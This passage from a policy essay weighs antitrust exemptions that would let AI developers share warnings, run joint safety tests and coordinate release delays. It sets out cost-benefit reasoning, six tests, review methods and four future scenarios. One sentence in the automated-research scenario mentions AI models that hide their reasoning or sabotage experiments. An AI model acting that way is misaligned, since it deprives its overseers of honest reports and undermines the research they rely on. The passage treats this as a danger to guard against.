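The commission also rejected a common argument for exemptions, that businesses need to be certain they won't be sued. A witness for ocean carriers had said that without immunity they would not attempt even agreements that were probably lawful. The commission answered that hundreds of thousands of businesses manage the same legal risk every day. That answer is a problem for AI developers, whose case for exempting warnings and joint tests rests mainly on legal certainty.

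The answer is less convincing for AI than for shipping. Carriers that are too cautious to share port equipment mostly hurt themselves and their customers, but if a developer's lawyers block a warning about a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who have no dealings with any developer. Legal certainty is therefore worth more to the public in AI safety, but developers may not need a full exemption to get it. One commissioner, Bobby Burchfield, thought governments should make more use of programmes that confirm in advance that a plan is lawful.

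Exporters already have a similar option under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982. They can apply to the Department of Commerce for a certificate covering specified joint activities, and the Department of Justice also reviews the application. A certificate protects its holder from criminal antitrust charges and treble damages, and courts presume that the certified conduct is lawful. About 80 certificates were in effect when the commission reported. Most commissioners saw no need for them, because the government certified only conduct that was lawful anyway. That restriction would be an advantage if certificates were offered to AI developers planning a joint test. A certificate would protect them better than a business review letter without permitting anything harmful.

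Another commissioner, Jonathan Jacobson, supported strict criteria but wanted the commission to apply them to individual exemptions in more depth. He would ask whether ordinary antitrust rules would damage an important public goal and whether an exemption is necessary to protect it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer antitrust exemption should be eliminated federal commission says* (2007). None of the industries the commission examined came close to passing this test.

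### Weighing costs and benefits

At a December hearing of the Antitrust Modernization Commission (2005), Darren Bush and Gregory Leonard explained a framework they had prepared with Stephen Ross for the commission's work on exemptions. Under the framework, Congress would first gather information, mostly from the companies that want the exemption, since they know most about its benefits, but also from opponents, agencies and academics. It would then ask whether any recognised justification applies. Congress could accept justifications other than lower prices, but it should normally refuse the exemption if the conduct is already lawful. Finally, it would compare the exemption's costs and benefits.

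The comparison uses the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a policy is worthwhile if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners never compensate the losers. Suppose a 60-day delay deprives ten million subscribers of improvements worth $2 a month each, a total loss of $40 million. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack on power stations that would cause $10 billion in losses by at least 0.4 percentage points. If the delay lasted a year, subscribers would lose $240 million, and it would have to lower the chance by at least 2.4 percentage points.

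Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, but the calculation helps a reviewer see how much safety a longer delay would have to provide. Leonard stressed that analysts should list even the costs and benefits they cannot quantify. Congress could also give some groups' losses more weight, for example by treating harm to people who never chose to use AI as more serious than inconvenience to a subscriber.

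Members of the commission doubted that Congress would do this well. Jonathan Yarowsky pointed out that a committee might hold a hearing on an exemption in the morning and another on counterterrorism law in the afternoon, so he expected the framework's procedures to be more useful than its economics. Peter Carstensen, a law professor who testified, also had reservations about Congress's ability to weigh costs and benefits, but supported putting the burden on those who want an exemption.

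Bush also proposed testing an exemption after some years by checking whether companies do more of what it was meant to encourage. If nothing has changed, the exemption had no effect. This test suits AI safety better than looking for disasters that did not happen. A reviewer could count the warnings developers exchanged, the unreleased models they tested for one another and the days they took to repair shared flaws. More cooperation does not prove that anyone is safer, and developers could exchange trivial warnings to improve their figures, so someone would also have to judge whether the warnings were useful.

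### The OECD's questions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has addressed exemptions that already exist. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Competition Policy and Exempted or Regulated Sectors* (1979), governments should ask three questions about each:

1. Do the original reasons for it still apply?
2. How far has it achieved its aims, and at what cost?
3. Could ordinary competition, or a milder restriction, now achieve the same aims?

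The recommendation adds that exemptions should be "no broader than necessary" and that governments should try to detect agreements that companies were supposed to file but did not. In regulated industries, only restrictions that officials require or expressly approve should be exempt. The AI bill would not meet that standard.

In 2019 the OECD replaced this text with a general recommendation on policies that restrict competition. According to the OECD, governments should now have permanent arrangements for reviewing such policies. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) gives officials a method for finding unnecessary restrictions and designing milder ones. The International Competition Network's *Recommended Practices for Competition Assessment*, written for competition agencies, also covers looking for a less restrictive alternative.

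### Six tests for an AI exemption

None of these bodies had frontier AI in mind, but a reviewer could turn their criteria into six tests.

#### Necessity

The conduct must be likely to break competition law without an exemption, and the developers must be unable to get the same safety benefit separately or through a less restrictive agreement. A joint delay easily meets the first condition, but it may fail the second if each developer could release its model with the hacking ability blocked.

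Technical warnings would normally not qualify for an exemption unless, as Felstead suggests, unfounded fears of a lawsuit deter developers from sending them. A reviewer could check this by asking each developer, in confidence, which projects its lawyers stopped and why. If several developers had abandoned the same kind of harmless exchange, some protection would be justified, though guidance might be enough.

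#### Narrow conduct

The exemption should specify what companies may do, to which models and for how long. For example, "hold back for 60 days any model that scores above 80% on this hacking test" is narrow enough to check, unlike "develop AI at a safe pace". Developers also have reason to want precise wording, because courts tend to read exemptions narrowly and vague terms could leave developers unprotected.

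Agreements on prices should stay illegal at every level of coordination. So should any agreement that limits how much a company spends on safety, how early it installs a safeguard or what it tells the public about one.

#### A safety reason that someone independent has checked

One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise". Congress could deal with this by dividing the work between a technical evaluator and the competition authority. The evaluator would decide whether the model has the dangerous ability, whether the agreement would reduce the danger, and whether an equally capable model is already available elsewhere. The competition authority would decide how much customers stand to lose and whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough.

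The authority should choose the evaluator, because one hired by the developers would have a reason to please them. In an emergency, the developers could begin the delay on the day they give notice, and the evaluator could report within two weeks. If the evaluator found no serious danger, any further delay would no longer be protected.

#### Access for smaller and open-weight developers

A developer's small size should not keep it from receiving a warning. Participants could still require it to keep the details secret, as long as they follow the same rule themselves. They should also be free to exclude a company if they have good evidence that it is copying their models, or if it cannot keep a secret.

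Standards are harder to make fair. If a standard requires developers to monitor users' requests, no open-weight model can meet it. A standard based on results would require that a model not help an attacker even after tampering. Some open-weight models would fail that too, but because they are dangerous rather than because of how their makers distribute them.

Small developers also run a larger legal risk relative to their size. The Antitrust Modernization Commission explains that under US antitrust law, one member of an unlawful agreement can end up paying nearly all the damages and cannot make the others contribute. A start-up that joins a delay with three much larger companies could therefore face a judgment based on those companies' sales. An exemption that only the largest companies can afford to rely on would strengthen their position, so Congress should at least limit each participant's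 liability to its own share of the harm.

#### Disclosure

The government should publish the participants' names and the general purpose of an agreement as soon as it starts, and the technical details once they can no longer help an attacker. Participants should also have to record the facts that justify the agreement, such as how many independent developers there are, what the model can do, and how far behind the best open-weight model is, because a reviewer could not compare a reason as general as "cyber risk" with current conditions. The commission wanted Congress to record its reasons for each exemption so that later reviewers could make this comparison.

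#### Protection that matches the coordination

Stronger protection makes sense only where the legal risk is greater, and it should come with stricter conditions.

| Coordination | Suitable protection | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Guidance; an exemption if lawyers still block useful exchanges | Technical content only |
| Joint tests | Rule of reason and no treble damages, or a certificate | Each developer stays free to release its model |
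| Common standards | Same as for joint tests | Open to small developers; a minimum, with no ceiling |
| Coordinated delay | No damages, but the government can still seek an injunction | Independent check, official approval and a fixed end date |

Limiting damages would not be enough for a delay. In the example of the ten million subscribers, a limit would reduce the bill from $120 million to $40 million, which might still stop a developer from joining. The commission generally preferred single damages to a rule that allows only government injunctions and court declarations of what is lawful. But it preferred either one to a complete exemption, because under either one a court could still stop harmful conduct.

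### Four ways to revisit an exemption

#### A sunset clause

An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep the exemption, but the exemption may end for reasons unrelated to its merits, as happened twice with the US cybersecurity law. A deadline can also make a bad exemption too easy to pass. At the 2005 hearing, commissioner Stephen Cannon said that a sunset clause is sometimes added just to get a bill passed. The commission warned Congress not to create exemptions on the theory that it could reconsider them later.

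Choosing the date is also difficult. The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Introduction and Recommendations* counts seven federal reviews of antitrust law in almost seventy years, but describes high-technology products whose life cycles last months. Ten years would be far too long for an AI exemption, while a six-month term would expire before developers had set up a secure way to share information.

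#### A scheduled review

Under a scheduled review, officials report at fixed intervals, but the exemption continues unless someone acts. Companies can plan, and nobody can demand concessions in exchange for renewing the exemption. However, a report may lead to no action. Good reviews are also expensive. Deborah Platt Majoras, who chaired the FTC when the commission was at work, said that the agency would consider studying the effects of exemptions if it had the resources. An underfunded reviewer would probably depend on the developers' own data.

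#### A material-change clause

Officials can use a material-change clause to respond to events nobody predicted. But companies cannot be sure what counts as a material change, and an administration could threaten to find one in order to win an unrelated concession. Officials may also leave the power unused, as the European Commission apparently did with overlapping shipping consortia. The ACCC must consult before it revokes an authorisation, which reduces the risk of abuse.

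#### Measurable triggers

Congress could instead list events that automatically start a review:

- two frontier developers merge, or one buys a large stake in another;
- the number of independent frontier developers falls below four;
- an open-weight model matches the ability that an agreement holds back;
- a model passes a capability threshold, such as completing a major research project without human help;
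- a law on licensing AI models takes effect.

Triggers are more predictable than a general clause, but people will argue about them. Google owns more than a tenth of Anthropic but has no voting rights, and lawyers could spend months disputing whether the two companies are independent. A capability test can become too easy within a year. Developers might also avoid running a test if the result could end their protection, so an outside evaluator should run it. Companies can also lose their protection because of a merger they had no part in, which is a reason to let a trigger start a review instead of ending the exemption.

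#### The cost of uncertain protection

All four methods make protection less certain, which may deter the cooperation that the exemption is meant to allow. Suppose developers in the 60-day example see a 20% chance that officials will withdraw protection for the time they have already waited and that subscribers will then win $120 million. Their expected cost is $24 million, so they may decide not to wait at all.

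Congress can remove most of this risk by making every change apply only to future conduct, as section 708 does. Developers would still hesitate to build something expensive, such as a shared high-security testing centre, if they might have to close it within a year, so a notice period of a year or two would help for such projects. A delay in releasing models needs much less notice, because developers can end it by releasing them.

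The methods work better together. An exemption for AI could last four years, require an independent report in the third year, and include triggers for earlier reviews. Each delay would also have its own end date, usually within weeks of its start. If Congress failed to renew the exemption on time, agreements already under way could run to their own end dates.

### Four scenarios

Suppose there are five independent frontier developers, and Congress has passed an exemption that meets the six tests. The exemption covers warnings, joint testing and short delays.

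#### Two frontier developers merge

The merged company no longer needs an exemption to coordinate its two halves. It could decide alone to hold back all its models, which would leave customers with three other developers. Before the merger, they would have had four if one developer had done the same.

Delays that include the merged company should become harder to approve, because a promise between it and one rival would now cover three of the original five developers. The authority should review existing delays within weeks and allow new ones only for specific emergencies. It should not end all existing delays, because a delay is also more effective when fewer developers remain outside it.

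Protection for warnings should stay as it is. Joint tests can continue too, but with fewer companies involved, each could more easily work out what the others are about to release. An evaluator could run the tests and report only the safety results.

#### Open-weight models catch up

Once open-weight models are as good at hacking as the delayed models, the exemption should stop covering delays based on hacking ability, even though competition from open-weight models also makes these delays less harmful to customers. The exemption could still cover delays based on other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, if open-weight models still lag in those areas.

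The authority could act before open-weight models have caught up completely, by limiting each delay to the number of months they trail on the relevant test. If they are four months behind, a delay of up to four months can still give defenders time, but the last two months of a six-month delay would mostly hurt customers. Estimates of the gap are uncertain, so the authority should measure it again during any long delay.

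Warnings should reach more people in this scenario, because nobody can recall a model the public has already downloaded. Developers would need to cooperate with software makers, cloud companies and the publishers of open-weight models to repair weaknesses quickly. Joint action against distillation would need closer scrutiny, because once free models are equally capable, it protects the developers' income more than it protects the public.

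#### AI research becomes largely automated

An exemption that covers only agreements on releasing models would miss much of the danger, since a developer could withhold a model from the public while using thousands of copies of it to build the next one. Congress would have to widen the exemption to cover agreements on internal use and training. Evaluators would then need access to records of how each company uses its computers.

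The case for acting jointly would also be stronger, since a developer that paused alone could fall behind within weeks. But customers would lose more from each day of delay. If research moved three times as fast, a 60-day delay would hold back as much progress as 180 days did before. Approvals should therefore last for less time, perhaps 20 or 30 days, with a new check before any extension. That might still be long enough for software makers, since they could also use AI to write their repairs faster.

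Warnings about models that hide their reasoning or sabotage experiments should have the clearest protection, because a faulty automated researcher could pass its faults on to its successors. Joint research would need narrower limits. A method that makes automated researchers more reliable also makes them more productive, so developers who share everything in the name of safety could end up running a single research programme. They should share test results and descriptions of failures freely, but get approval before pooling training methods.

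#### The government gains the power to block releases

Companies that obey a government order to wait do not need an exemption, so most protection for joint delays should end. They might still need one for the days between discovering a danger and getting the regulator's decision. That protection should stop when the regulator decides, even if it allows the release. Otherwise, the leading developers could overrule the regulator by jointly keeping a safe model off the market. A developer that thinks the regulator is wrong could still hold back its own model.

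Exemptions should continue to protect warnings and joint tests, and could expand to cover evidence that developers prepare together for the regulator. Without that evidence, the regulator would have to rely on whatever each company chose to tell it about its own models.

Congress should also say in the licensing law how far competition law still applies. The commission recommends this for every regulated industry, because if a statute doesn't address the question, courts have to work out whether Congress meant to exempt the companies. Developers might argue that a regulator's general power over AI safety protects any private deal they make about it, but one sentence in the statute could rule that out.

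If the new power covers releases but not training or internal use, the exemption should end only for agreements about releases, so that developers could still seek approval for a short joint pause in training. Congress should also delay the change until the regulator can decide cases. A new regulator may need a year or more after the president signs the law to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, and until then an urgent request to block a release could go unanswered.
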